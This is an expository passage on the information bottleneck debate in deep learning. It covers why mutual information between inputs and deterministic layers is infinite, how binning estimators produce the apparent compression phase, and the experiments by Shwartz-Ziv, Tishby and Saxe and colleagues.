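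The two weights in the table can belong to networks that behave identically. Saxe and colleagues consider a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the original and rescaled networks generalise equally well. But if an analyst adds noise with s = 0.1 to the hidden unit of each network, the measured information is 3.3 bits in the original and 0.5 bits in the rescaled one.

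One could try to ignore the infinite total and track only the changes. As s goes to 0, the difference between the two columns approaches a finite value, log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues used this idea in one of their checks. They estimated a layer's entropy from the distances between neighbouring activations, and noted that this entropy differs from the mutual information only by a constant if one assumes the same independent noise for every input. This does measure how far the activations spread out relative to a fixed amount of noise, but in the linear network that spread changes by a factor of 10 while the function stays the same. Noise that is part of the network's own operation is different, because the later layers have to work with it.

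### The theorem of Amjad and Geiger

Amjad and Geiger proved that the infinity holds for whole classes of networks. Their theorem concerns deterministic feed-forward networks and makes two main assumptions:

- The distribution of X has a continuous component, with a density that is continuous on a closed and bounded set. The rest of the distribution can have any form.
- The activation function either has a continuous and strictly positive derivative, like tanh and the sigmoid, or is bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function changes the distance between any two points by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Leaky ReLU is an example.

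Then I(X;T) = ∞ for every hidden layer and almost every choice of weight matrices. The exceptions include a matrix of zeros, which makes the layer constant, so I(X;T) = 0.

The proof follows a quantity called information dimension through the network. Round every activation in T down to a multiple of 1/m, call the result T_m, and let m grow:

d(T) = lim H(T_m) / log₂ m.

The dimension is how many bits of entropy each extra bit of precision adds. It is 1 for a uniform variable on an interval, 2 for a uniform variable on a square, and 0 for a variable with finitely many values. A variable that equals 0 half the time and is otherwise uniform on an interval has dimension 1/2.

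If a layer's output T has positive dimension, its mutual information with the input X is infinite. Let T_m be T rounded to a grid that gets finer as m increases. T_m is a discrete function of X, so I(X;T_m) = H(T_m), which grows without limit as m increases. T_m is also a function of T, so by the data processing inequality I(X;T) is at least I(X;T_m) for every m.

We still need to show that the dimension stays positive from layer to layer. We first consider the case where the whole input distribution has a density on a bounded set.

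1. An input with N components has dimension N.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix can reduce the dimension, but for almost every matrix the new dimension is the smaller of the old dimension and the number of units in the new layer. This follows from a 1997 theorem by Hunt and Kaloshin.
3. Applying the activation function leaves the dimension unchanged. Although tanh flattens out far from 0, the weighted sums stay within a bounded region, where its slope is always above some positive number. There it stretches or shrinks distances only by bounded factors.

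Repeating steps 2 and 3 shows that the correlation dimension of a layer equals the smallest width among the input and the layers up to that point, which is at least 1. Correlation dimension is closely related to information dimension, but it replaces entropy with a measure of how often two independent draws fall in the same cell. The information dimension is never smaller than the correlation dimension, so it is positive too. If only a fraction p of the input distribution is continuous, the layer's information dimension is at least p times what it would be if the whole distribution were continuous, so it is still positive.

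### Why a narrow layer does not help

If the 2017 network received continuous inputs, the dimension would fall from 12 at the input to 2 in the last layer, but the mutual information would be infinite in every layer.

A layer can discard much of its input and still have infinite mutual information with it. Let X = (X₁, X₂) be uniform on a square and let T = X₁. The layer discards X₂ and maps a whole line of inputs to each output, but T still determines every digit of X₁, so I(X;T) is infinite. With finite data, the mutual information stayed constant because the layer gave each input a different output. In the continuous case, a narrow layer can merge infinitely many inputs without changing the mutual information. The equation for the loss between two layers, I(X;T1) = I(X;T2) + I(X;T1|T2), becomes ∞ = ∞ + ∞.

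This also makes the bottleneck objective, I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), infinite for almost every choice of weights. The label term I(T;Y) cannot offset the infinite I(X;T), because it is no larger than the entropy of the label, which is at most about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Amjad and Geiger therefore call the problem of minimising the objective ill-posed. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* gives an example with two independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean is unknown. The average of the draws is a minimal sufficient statistic for the mean, while the pair of draws is sufficient but not minimal. Both have infinite mutual information with the data, so minimising I(X;T) gives no reason to prefer the average.

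The same paper proposes a finite substitute, which subtracts from h(T) the average logarithm of the factor by which the layer stretches its input. With one input and one unit, T = f(X), the substitute is

C(X,T) = h(T) − E[log₂ |f′(X)|],

where E denotes the average over X. For T = wX with X uniform on [0, 1], this gives log₂ w − log₂ w = 0 for every positive w, so rescaling no longer matters. If X is uniform on [−1, 1], then T = X gives 1 bit and T = |X| gives 0, because the second function loses the sign. The substitute therefore detects this kind of merging, but it has the same value for all one-to-one functions of X.

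Penalising the substitute did little to improve accuracy. A 20-layer network trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 81.5% accuracy with no penalty, 81.6% with the smallest penalty and 75.8% with the largest. Ordinary training reached 81.7%. In a smaller network, the entropy and stretching terms differed between ordinary training and training with the penalty, which suggests that ordinary training was not minimising the substitute as a side effect.

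### Layers without a density

Saxe and colleagues derived the infinite value from h(T) − h(T|X), which requires h(T) to be finite. This condition fails when a layer has more units than the input has components. If a single input X feeds two tanh units, the pair of activations traces a curve in the plane as X varies. A curve has no area, so T has no density on the plane, h(T) is −∞, and the formula gives −∞ + ∞, which is undefined. The theorem still applies because it relies on dimension, and the curve has dimension 1. One of the two units alone also has infinite information about X, so the pair does too.

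Such layers are common. For example, a network that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST has 784 inputs and 1,024 units in its first hidden layer, so that layer could not have a density even if the inputs were continuous.

### ReLU and step functions

The theorem does not cover ReLU or step functions, whose flat parts can turn a continuous input into a discrete output. For example, if X is uniform on [−1, 1] and a unit outputs only its sign, the mutual information is 1 bit. *GILBO* (2018) explains that identifying a real number takes infinitely many yes-or-no questions, and learning its sign saves exactly one. The limit of m bits for a layer of m step units also holds for continuous inputs.

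A ReLU layer has finite information about its input only if its output is purely discrete. In the small ReLU network from the finite-data example, the output T is 0 up to x = a, rises until a + 0.1 and is flat after that. Let X be uniform on two separate intervals, from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1. While a is between 0.2 and 0.7, the slope lies in the gap between the intervals. T is then 0 for one interval and 0.1 for the other, so it has 1 bit of information about X. If a rises to 0.75, inputs between 0.8 and 0.85 fall on the slope. T varies continuously with these inputs, so the mutual information is infinite even though they make up only an eighth of the distribution. When a reaches 1, every input maps to 0 and the information is 0.

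Amjad and Geiger use a similar example, which depends on the gap, to show that ReLU networks can have a piecewise constant objective even with continuous inputs. If X is normally distributed with mean 0, a single ReLU unit T = max(0, X) outputs 0 half the time and has a continuous distribution otherwise. Dividing the positive half into 2^k cells of equal probability gives 1 + k/2 bits, which grows without limit as k increases, so the mutual information between X and T is infinite. The same is true of any first-layer ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs, provided its weights are not all zero, because the unit is then on for some range of inputs.

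*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* states that its result covers any deep network. This is too broad, because the proof assumes the output has a continuous distribution, and a ReLU network's output can be constant.

Computers round numbers, and rounding is itself a step function. According to *GILBO*, storing a real number between −1 and 1 in the usual 32-bit format leaves 26 bits of information about it, so any layer of a network that receives one such number can have at most 26 bits about it. Kawaguchi and colleagues assume a finite set of inputs because, they argue, this covers any realistic computer implementation.

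Even with finite precision, the amount of information depends on the number format and the set of possible inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so its entropy is at most 6,272 bits. With exact arithmetic, a tanh layer would preserve all of that entropy for almost every choice of weights. A layer of 20 units stored as 32-bit numbers can hold at most 640 bits, and a different number format would give a different limit. If the 10,000 test images are the only possible inputs, the layer can hold at most 13.3 bits of information about them. Geiger considers a continuous distribution an appropriate model for such images, and under that model the information is infinite.

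### Estimating an infinite quantity

A binned estimate of mutual information from a finite sample is always finite, even when the true value is infinite. Suppose we draw 1,000 values of X uniformly from [0, 1], set T = X, and estimate the mutual information by counting how many values fall in each bin. The true value is infinite, but with 16 equal bins the estimate is close to 4 bits. With a billion bins, almost every value has a bin to itself and the estimate is close to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of bins or the logarithm of the number of samples, and the experimenter chooses both numbers.

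Amjad and Geiger therefore advise against estimating I(X;T) under the conditions of their theorem, since estimators are valid only when the true value is finite. They write that an estimate "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the mutual information. More data or a better estimator would not help, because the true value is infinite whatever the weights are. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also treats the value as infinite "for practically all regimes of interest" when inputs are continuous and activation functions are reasonable.

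An estimate can still change during training in a way that reflects something about the network. According to *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023), the curve for a deterministic network with continuous inputs can only be interpreted geometrically, as a description of how the activations are arranged in space. If the bins or the assumed noise stay the same and the estimate falls, the activations of different inputs have become harder to tell apart at that resolution.

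## The 2017 experiment and the binning it relied on

The dispute over compression began with a small, artificial experiment in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks on a task with 4,096 equally likely inputs. For almost all weights, the exact mutual information between the input and each hidden layer is 12 bits. But the values they plotted rose and fell during training because they sorted the activations into 30 bins before computing the information.

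### The task and the network

Each input is a pattern of twelve binary digits, which represent twelve points distributed uniformly over a sphere. The labelling rule is unaffected by rotations and reflections of the sphere, which divide the 4,096 patterns into 64 groups. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby computed a number from each pattern and labelled the pattern by comparing that number with a threshold, which they set so that the two labels were about equally common. They made the label slightly random for patterns whose numbers were close to the threshold. The mutual information between the pattern and the label is therefore about 0.99 bits.

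In this task, a layer could compress the 12-bit input by at least half without losing any information about the label. It would only have to keep the pattern's group, which carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

The main network has layer widths 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, including the inputs and outputs. The hidden units use tanh and the output units use a sigmoid. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of training examples, with no penalty on the size of the weights or activations. They repeated the training 50 times, each time with new random initial weights and a new random selection of training patterns (85% of all patterns in the main runs). They computed the mutual information over all 4,096 patterns, so a layer's information about the label also reflects how well it separates patterns the network never saw in training.

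### The three claims

At the start of training, the deeper layers had little information about the label. During the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label and moved up in the information plane. For the rest of the 10,000 epochs, they mainly lost information about the input and moved left. The paths of the 50 networks were so similar that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged them.

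One of the three main claims they drew from these plots was that training has two phases, a short fitting phase and a much longer compression phase. The fitting phase was expected, since training rewards correct labels, but the compression phase was a surprise because nothing in the training procedure was designed to produce it. They saw the same two phases with a second, less symmetric labelling rule and thought the pattern might be general, but they had little evidence from larger problems. On MNIST they examined only the gradients and inferred that compression should occur.

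Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that compression explains generalisation, writing that they believed it to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. Their own results make this harder to accept, because the measured I(X;T) fell both when data were plentiful and the networks generalised well, and when data were scarce and they generalised poorly. When trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost label information as they compressed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as overfitting and attributed it largely to the compression phase.

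Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also claimed that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. As evidence, they compared the average gradient with its variation from batch to batch. Early in training the average was much larger, so the weights moved in a consistent direction. After about 350 epochs the variation was much larger, so the weights moved almost at random, constrained only to keep the training error low. This change came at about the same epoch as the turn to the left in the information plane. They argued that such random movement spreads the weights as widely as the constraint allows, which maximises H(X|T) and therefore lowers I(X;T), since H(X) is fixed.

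The weak point of the argument is the step from random changes in the weights to an increase in H(X|T). In a tanh network with known weights, the exact H(X|T) is zero for almost every choice of weights, so moving the weights at random cannot increase it. The argument can only work for a coarser version of T, such as the binned one.

Saxe and colleagues tested the claim that random gradients cause compression. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, so its gradients don't vary between batches. They measured about as much compression as with stochastic gradient descent. They also found the change from consistent to random gradients in networks that did not compress. Random gradients are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the measured compression.

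The fall in measured mutual information is easy to reproduce. Saxe and colleagues obtained it with the original code, and Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, obtained it when averaging over 50 training runs. The disagreement is about what the plotted values measure.

### The estimator step by step

To compute the position of one layer at one epoch, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did the following:

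1. They fixed the weights, ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and recorded the activations.
2. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, each 1/15 (about 0.067) wide, and replaced each activation with the number of its bin.
3. They treated the list of bin numbers for the whole layer as a single value, bin(T). Two patterns have the same bin(T) only if they agree on the bin of every unit.
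4. They counted how many patterns had each value of bin(T), and how often each label occurred among them, and computed both mutual informations from these frequencies.

For example, in a layer of two units, the activations (0.50, −0.31) and (0.52, −0.28) both fall in the bin pair (23, 11). The estimator therefore treats them as identical, even though the next layer receives different values.

Since bin(T) is a function of the pattern, the horizontal coordinate is simply the entropy of the binned activations:

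I(X;bin(T)) = H(bin(T)).

In *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021) label the horizontal axis of their plots with this entropy instead of I(X;T), to make explicit that the values depend on the estimator.

We can calculate this entropy with the formula for exact collisions, counting patterns that share all their bins as if they had collided. If k₁ patterns share one combination of bins, k₂ share another, and so on, then

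H(bin(T)) = 12 − Σ (kⱼ/4096) log₂ kⱼ.

If half the patterns share one combination of bins and each remaining pattern has its own, the binned estimate is 12 − ½ × 11 = 6.5 bits. If the patterns instead divide evenly between two combinations, it is 1 bit. The exact I(X;T) is 12 bits in both cases, as long as no two patterns have exactly the same activations.

Two limits apply to the binned value. A layer of d units with m bins each has mᵈ possible combinations of bins, and N patterns can occupy at most N of them, so

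H(bin(T)) ≤ min(log₂ N, d log₂ m).

With 30 bins, each unit adds at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. For the layers of the 2017 network this gives:

| Units in the layer | d log₂ 30 | Upper limit on the binned value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.1 | 12 |
| 7 | 34.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 24.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Only the output layer has too few bin combinations to give each of the 4,096 input patterns its own. Even the three-unit layer has 27,000. So when the mutual information measured for a hidden layer falls below 12 bits, the cause is how the activations are distributed over the bins.

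The 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs, so counting gives H(bin(T)) exactly. With photographs or handwritten digits, the available images are only a sample, so counting introduces a further error. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) demonstrated this in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, using artificial data of known entropy. They drew 1,000 random vectors of D binary digits and estimated the entropy by counting. When the digits were fair coin tosses, the true entropy was D bits, but the estimate began to fall short when D reached about 7 or 8. It levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, once nearly every vector in the sample was unique.

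As a rule of thumb, they consider 10,000 samples enough for about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. Two units with 30 bins each have 900 combinations, and three have 27,000. By this standard, MNIST's 10,000 test images are enough for a 30-bin estimate in a layer of one or two units, but not in a wider layer.

### Changing the width of the bins

Take 512 data points in four equally large classes, and suppose that a layer gathers each class into a tight group. Geiger uses this arrangement to show how much the result depends on the bins. The activations are the same in every row of the table:

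| Width of the bins | Bits about the input | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| One bin covers all the points | 0 | 0 |
| Each class has its own bin | 2 | 2 |
| Each point has its own bin | 9 | 2 |

Read alone, the first row would suggest that the layer had lost everything, the second that it had compressed perfectly, and the third that it had not compressed at all. Shrinking all the activations by some factor has the same effect as widening the bins by that factor. A layer can therefore move from the third row to the second during training without any two points coming to share an activation.

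When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed the bins, the 2017 curves rose to 12 bits because each pattern eventually had its own combination of bins, as in the third row. They therefore attribute the rise and fall seen with wider bins to estimation error, if the curves are taken as estimates of I(X;T).

Lorenzen and colleagues retrained the 2017 network and compared 30, 100 and 256 bins. With 30 bins and tanh units, both phases were clearly visible in every layer. With more bins, the measured information about the input and the label increased in every layer, and the curves for some layers came so close together near the maximum that they were hard to tell apart. In the other layers, the two phases were still visible at 256 bins, so the measured compression does not occur only with 30 bins. With 256 bins, each bin is less than 0.008 wide, but some patterns still came to share bins during training.

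The same comparison for ReLU networks requires the experimenter to choose an upper limit for the bins, because ReLU activations have none, whereas tanh activations lie between −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues used the largest activation that occurred during training and divided the range up to that value into 100 bins. They saw no compression in the ReLU layers, and Lorenzen and colleagues obtained the same result with 100 bins.

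The choice of range became one of the main points of dispute. In his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), supervised by Tishby, Shwartz-Ziv objects that using a single range for all layers and epochs mixes unrelated factors, because the network is different at every epoch. For example, if the largest activation in any layer or epoch is 100, each of 100 bins has a width of 1. A layer whose activations all lie between 0 and 1 then has a measured mutual information of 0 bits, even if its activation patterns are well separated relative to its own scale.

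One alternative is to refit the bins to the activations at each epoch. Basirat and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST in a network with a two-unit layer. The fixed bins were 0.5 wide, while the adaptive bins divided each unit's current range into ten. During training with a penalty on large weights, the region occupied by the two activations shrank from about 47 by 69 to about 7 by 7. With fixed bins, this shrinkage reduced the number of possible bin combinations from about 13,000 to about 200, and the upper limit on the measured information from 13.3 bits to about 7.6. With adaptive bins, there were about 100 combinations at every epoch, so the limit stayed near 6.6 bits.

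Fixed bins showed compression between the first and last epochs in this layer. Without the penalty, the region grew to about 88 by 116, and two of the three runs showed no compression with fixed bins. Multiplying all the activations by a constant changes the mutual information measured with fixed bins but not with adaptive ones, so the two methods measure different properties of the same layer.

Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), whose work Geiger reviews, went further and placed the bin boundaries at percentiles of each layer's activations, so bins were narrow where activations were dense and wide where they were sparse. For a layer with a single unit and no repeated activations, this method gives the same mutual information estimate at every epoch, because each bin contains the same share of the data. In wider layers the estimate can change, and they found that the changes depended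 on the random initial weights. In some runs it rose and then fell, in others it fell and then rose, and in others it only rose or did not change.

These choices help explain why the early exchanges settled so little. Lorenzen and colleagues recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to the paper during its review in 2017, writing that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly. They also presented a ReLU network that showed two phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two estimators that do not use bins and again did not find two phases. Morteza Noshad and colleagues later applied another estimator to the disputed ReLU network and found both phases.

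Geiger argues that such findings contradict each other only if they come from the same estimator. Two plots may both have a horizontal axis labeled "I(X;T)" and still show different quantities.

### Wide layers

In a wide layer, even very coarse bins may not merge any inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network with max-pooling on MNIST and gave each tanh unit two bins, one for activations up to 0 and one for positive activations. The binned information stayed close to log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer they plotted and throughout training.

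Binned activations in a layer of d units, with m bins per unit, can carry at most d log₂ m bits. The narrowest hidden layer has 128 units, so even with two bins the limit is 128 bits, or 2¹²⁸ combinations of bins. Almost every one of the 10,000 images had a combination to itself, so the signs of the activations were enough to identify it.

The activations kept changing even though the curve was flat. When Goldfeld and colleagues computed the binned entropy separately for each unit in the third layer, it gradually decreased in most of them over the 128 epochs. The value for the whole layer stayed flat because the combined activations of the 128 units still differed enough to distinguish the images.

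A similar result holds for fully connected layers of moderate width. Geiger cites a ReLU network that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST, with layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units. With bins 0.5 wide, the estimated mutual information between the input and each layer converged to the logarithm of the number of images. The 2017 network has between 2 and 10 units per layer, which is one reason its estimates could vary so much during training.

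### Violations of the data processing inequality

Binning can make information about the label appear to increase from one layer to the next, as it did for information about the input in an earlier example. Suppose two equally likely inputs with different labels give a tanh unit the activations 0.01 and 0.02. Both fall in the bin from 0 to 0.067, so the binned unit has 0 bits of information about either the input or the label. The next unit multiplies its input by 100 and applies tanh, which gives 0.76 and 0.96. These activations fall in different bins, so the second binned unit has 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label.

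Within a single layer, the data processing inequality does still guarantee that I(X;bin(T)) is at most I(X;T), because bin(T) is a function of T.

Lorenzen and colleagues found a violation of this kind in their ReLU network with 30 bins. At some points, the estimated label information was higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, which the inequality rules out for the true values. They concluded that the estimate had broken down completely at this setting. The violation was in I(T;Y), so coarse bins can distort the vertical axis of the information plane as well as the horizontal axis, I(X;T).

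An estimate can also obey the inequality and still be inaccurate. In the 2017 plots, the estimates of information about the input were lower for deeper layers, as the inequality requires. Geiger points out that the widths of the layers may be responsible. For instance, if each unit used only four of its 30 bins, the estimates for layers of five, four and three units could be at most 10, 8 and 6 bits. They could then decrease from layer to layer even if every layer preserved all 12 bits.

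### The defence of binning

The best reason to measure a binned layer is that any instrument, circuit or later stage of processing that reads the layer has a limit to its resolution, and cannot distinguish two activations that differ by less than that limit. If the limit is 1/15 and the boundaries match the bins, H(bin(T)) is exactly the number of bits that the reader receives about the input. This quantity is well defined, and it can change during training even though I(X;T) cannot.

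Shwartz-Ziv's thesis defends the information-plane approach by treating the variables as quantities stored at finite precision, and so already binned in practice, or equivalently as continuous quantities measured with a little independent noise. On this view, even a network with fixed weights can lose information between layers, because different inputs can be rounded to the same stored value near the flat ends of the activation function. Saxe and colleagues partly agree, noting that assuming bins or noise is common in the study of deterministic systems and that the result can serve as a measure of how complex a representation is.

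However, machine precision does not justify using 30 bins. Each bin in the 2017 experiment is more than a million times as wide as the largest gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers in the range from −1 to 1. The full-precision curves of Saxe and colleagues showed that rounding at the precision these networks use accounts for very little of the compression in the 2017 plots.

The rest of the network does not use binned activations either. In the example with a weight of 100, the next unit responds to a difference of 0.01, well below the width of a bin. Saxe and colleagues object more generally that the 2017 network had neither binning nor noise, in training or in testing, so the choice of either is somewhat arbitrary. The network computes the same outputs whether an experimenter later sorts its activations into 30 bins, 256 bins or none. A network that computed with coarse activations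 would have to learn to work with them, and Lorenzen and colleagues found that networks restricted to 16 levels per unit fitted the data less well.

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) treats binning as one of several choices that can make the plotted values finite, alongside added noise and other estimators. Such a choice reveals something about the network only if there is a reason for the bin width. One reason would be a physical device that reads the activations with a known error. Another would be evidence that networks generalise better when their layers can tolerate errors of that size, but Saxe and colleagues consider it unclear whether this kind of robustness affects generalisation at all.

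## How saturating activations make the binned value rise and fall

When an experimenter measures a tanh layer with fixed bins, the measured information can change during training only if the activations spread out or bunch together relative to those bins. Saxe and colleagues explained why they do both in turn. Training usually starts from small weights and makes them larger. As the weights grow, a tanh unit's activations first spread from the middle of its range across all the bins, then collect in the bins at the two ends. The measured information therefore rises and then falls, even in a network with a single hidden unit.

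### One tanh unit

Let the input X be a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden unit computes h = tanh(wX). We divide the range from −1 to 1 into thirty equal bins, and T is the bin that contains h. Since T is a function of X, I(X;T) = H(T), so we only need the probability of each bin.

Because tanh always rises, h lies between the bin edges bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ exactly when wX lies between atanh(bᵢ) and atanh(bᵢ₊₁), where atanh is the inverse of tanh. For positive w, the probability of the bin is therefore

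pᵢ = Φ(atanh(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(atanh(bᵢ)/w),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The binned information is Σ pᵢ log₂ (1/pᵢ).

The top bin, for example, runs from 14/15 to 1, and atanh(14/15) is about 1.68. At w = 1, an input has to exceed 1.68 to land in that bin, which happens 4.6% of the time. At w = 10 it only has to exceed 0.168, which happens 43% of the time. The same calculation for all 30 bins gives these values:

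| Weight w | Share of inputs in the two end bins | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 57% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

The exact mutual information between X and h is infinite in every row.

At w = 0.1, about 99% of the activations lie within 0.27 of zero and fall in eight bins. Tanh is almost a straight line there, so a larger weight spreads the activations over more bins. The value peaks just below w = 0.9, at close to the maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, because the 30 bins are then almost equally likely. As w grows further, more inputs reach the flat parts of the curve and the value falls. In the limit, every positive input lands in the top bin and every negative input in the bottom one, so T gives only the sign of X, which is 1 bit of information.

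The value also approaches 1 bit as w shrinks towards zero, because using an even number of bins, 30, puts a bin edge at zero. The two middle bins therefore separate positive from negative inputs however small the activations are. With 31 bins, the middle bin would straddle zero, and the value would approach 0 bits.

Using more bins only delays the fall. With m bins, an activation reaches the top bin when wX exceeds ½ ln(m − 1). Because tanh approaches 1 exponentially fast, this threshold grows slowly with m, from 1.7 for 30 bins to 2.8 for 256 and about 11 for 2³². This helps explain why the two phases were still visible in some layers at 256 bins, and why a few tanh units in the 2017 network eventually saturated even at machine precision.

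The rising part of the curve also depends on the binning. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that small initial weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins and so give a low entropy estimate early in training. In their binary networks, where each unit outputs 0 or 1, random initial weights produce varied patterns from the start. In several of these networks, the information about the input was highest at the first epoch.

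Saxe and colleagues also tried bins of equal width in the weighted sum wX instead of in tanh(wX). On the tanh(wX) scale, these bins are much narrower near −1 and 1 than near 0, so they still separate activations that equal bins would merge. With these bins, the information in the one-unit model kept rising as the weight grew, and most layers of the 2017 tanh network no longer showed compression. The network and its training were the same, so the difference came only from the choice of bins.

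### One ReLU unit

With ReLU, the hidden unit computes h = max(0, wX). Half the inputs are negative and land in the lowest bin. ReLU has no upper limit, so the other half spread over a range proportional to w. With bins 0.1 wide, the binned information is about 3.0 bits at w = 1, 4.8 at w = 10 and 6.5 at w = 100. Each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit, because it adds one bit for the positive half of the inputs and nothing for the negative half.

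This steady rise also depends on the bins. If the bins widened in proportion to w, the binned value for ReLU would be the same at every weight, because increasing w tenfold multiplies every activation by ten. So the one-unit model gives a rise and fall for tanh and a continuing rise for ReLU only when the bin width is fixed.

### From one unit to trained networks

In a layer of d tanh units, complete saturation leaves at most 2^d combinations of end bins, so the binned value is at most d bits and can fall further in narrower layers. The limits for the hidden layers of the 2017 network are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 bits, all below the 12 bits of the input.

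This explanation requires the weights to grow during training, and Saxe and colleagues argue that in a tanh network they almost have to. While the weights are small, every unit operates on the nearly straight part of the tanh curve, so the network can only compute a nearly linear function. For the network to learn a task that needs more than that, the weights must grow until some inputs reach the curved part. In the networks Saxe and colleagues trained, the weights did grow, and histograms showed the tanh activations moving into the flat regions of the curve.

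Saturation may also explain why training slows during the compression phase. A saturated unit's output barely changes when its weights change, so the gradients that pass through it are small.

With ReLU in place of tanh and 100 bins, the measured information in the hidden layers of the 2017 network rose throughout training. To check that this wasn't peculiar to a tiny network or to binning, Saxe and colleagues trained larger networks on MNIST, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs. They measured these with a kernel density estimator, which treats each activation vector as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud. If tᵢ is the activation vector for the ith of N inputs, the estimate is

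−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the clouds. This is an upper bound on the information the layer would carry if Gaussian noise of that size disturbed each activation.

The formula depends only on distances between activations. If all N vectors are far apart, every inner sum contains a single term close to 1, and the estimate is log₂ N. If all the vectors coincide, it is 0. If they form k equally large, tight and well-separated groups, it is log₂ k. Saxe and colleagues set σ² to 0.1, so σ is about 0.32, roughly a sixth of the range of a tanh unit. With this σ² and two inputs, the estimate is 0.04 bits if the activations are 0.1 apart and 0.99 bits if they are 1 apart.

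On MNIST, the tanh network compressed. The ReLU network didn't, except in its output layer, which used sigmoid units. These results come from one training run per network because they required so much computation. For the small 2017 task, Saxe and colleagues averaged over 50 runs and tested two more activation functions. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), levels off at both ends like tanh but more slowly, and it compressed modestly. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU and didn't compress. The one-unit model predicts this pattern across the four functions, but the pattern doesn't show that saturation is the only possible cause of compression. Saxe and colleagues note that a single unit can't represent some other possible causes, such as units becoming highly correlated or a layer discarding some directions of its input.

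### Tests of the link to generalisation

To look for those other causes, Saxe and colleagues turned to deep linear networks, in which each unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged and so cannot saturate. A "teacher" network with random weights generated the data by applying a linear rule to normally distributed inputs and adding noise to the result. A "student" network then learned from these examples. This setup lets one calculate the error on new data exactly.

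The exact mutual information is still infinite, so the measurement assumes noise with a variance of 1 in the hidden layer. Each independent direction of the layer then contributes a term of the same form as the formula for one noisy unit, ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²). The total increases as long as the weights grow in every direction.

Student networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units didn't compress. One generalised well, with little overfitting. Another learned from 100 examples in small batches and overfitted heavily, as linear networks tend to do when the number of examples equals the number of inputs. Their information about the input changed in similar ways during training, so it couldn't be used to predict which network would generalise well.

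In the opposite case, a tanh network trained on only 30% of the data for the 2017 task overfitted modestly while its layers compressed substantially. Together with the tanh and ReLU networks that generalised well, these results cover all four combinations of compression and generalisation. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation in general, at least when measured with these bins or this noise. The two could still be loosely correlated in particular kinds of network.

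Saxe and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds to the idea that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression, an idea their full-batch experiments had already contradicted. Even if random updates make the weights as varied as possible, the weights vary across training runs, while H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input for one fixed set of weights. There is no general reason why the weights from a single run should maximise H(X|T).

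A further experiment gives some support to the intuition behind the information bottleneck. If part of the input is pure noise, a network has to ignore it to generalise well. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear student 30 inputs that affected the teacher's output and 70 that didn't. The measured information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, and information about the whole input showed no compression.

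So the layer did come to suppress irrelevant inputs relative to the assumed noise, but it did so while learning the relevant ones, not in a later phase. A plot of the total I(X;T) would have hidden this change. An experimenter can see it only by knowing beforehand which inputs are irrelevant, which is easy in an artificial task but usually not with photographs.

### The exchange on OpenReview

The 2017 exchange over estimators took place on OpenReview, a site that publishes reviews and comments, while the machine-learning conference ICLR was reviewing the paper by Saxe and colleagues. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby titled their response "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together" and offered their two-phase ReLU network as a counterexample.

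Saxe and colleagues replied in a 2018 conference paper, using a kernel density estimator and an estimator based on distances between nearest neighbours. In 50 runs on the 2017 task, the nearest-neighbour estimate fell in several tanh layers but not in the ReLU layers.

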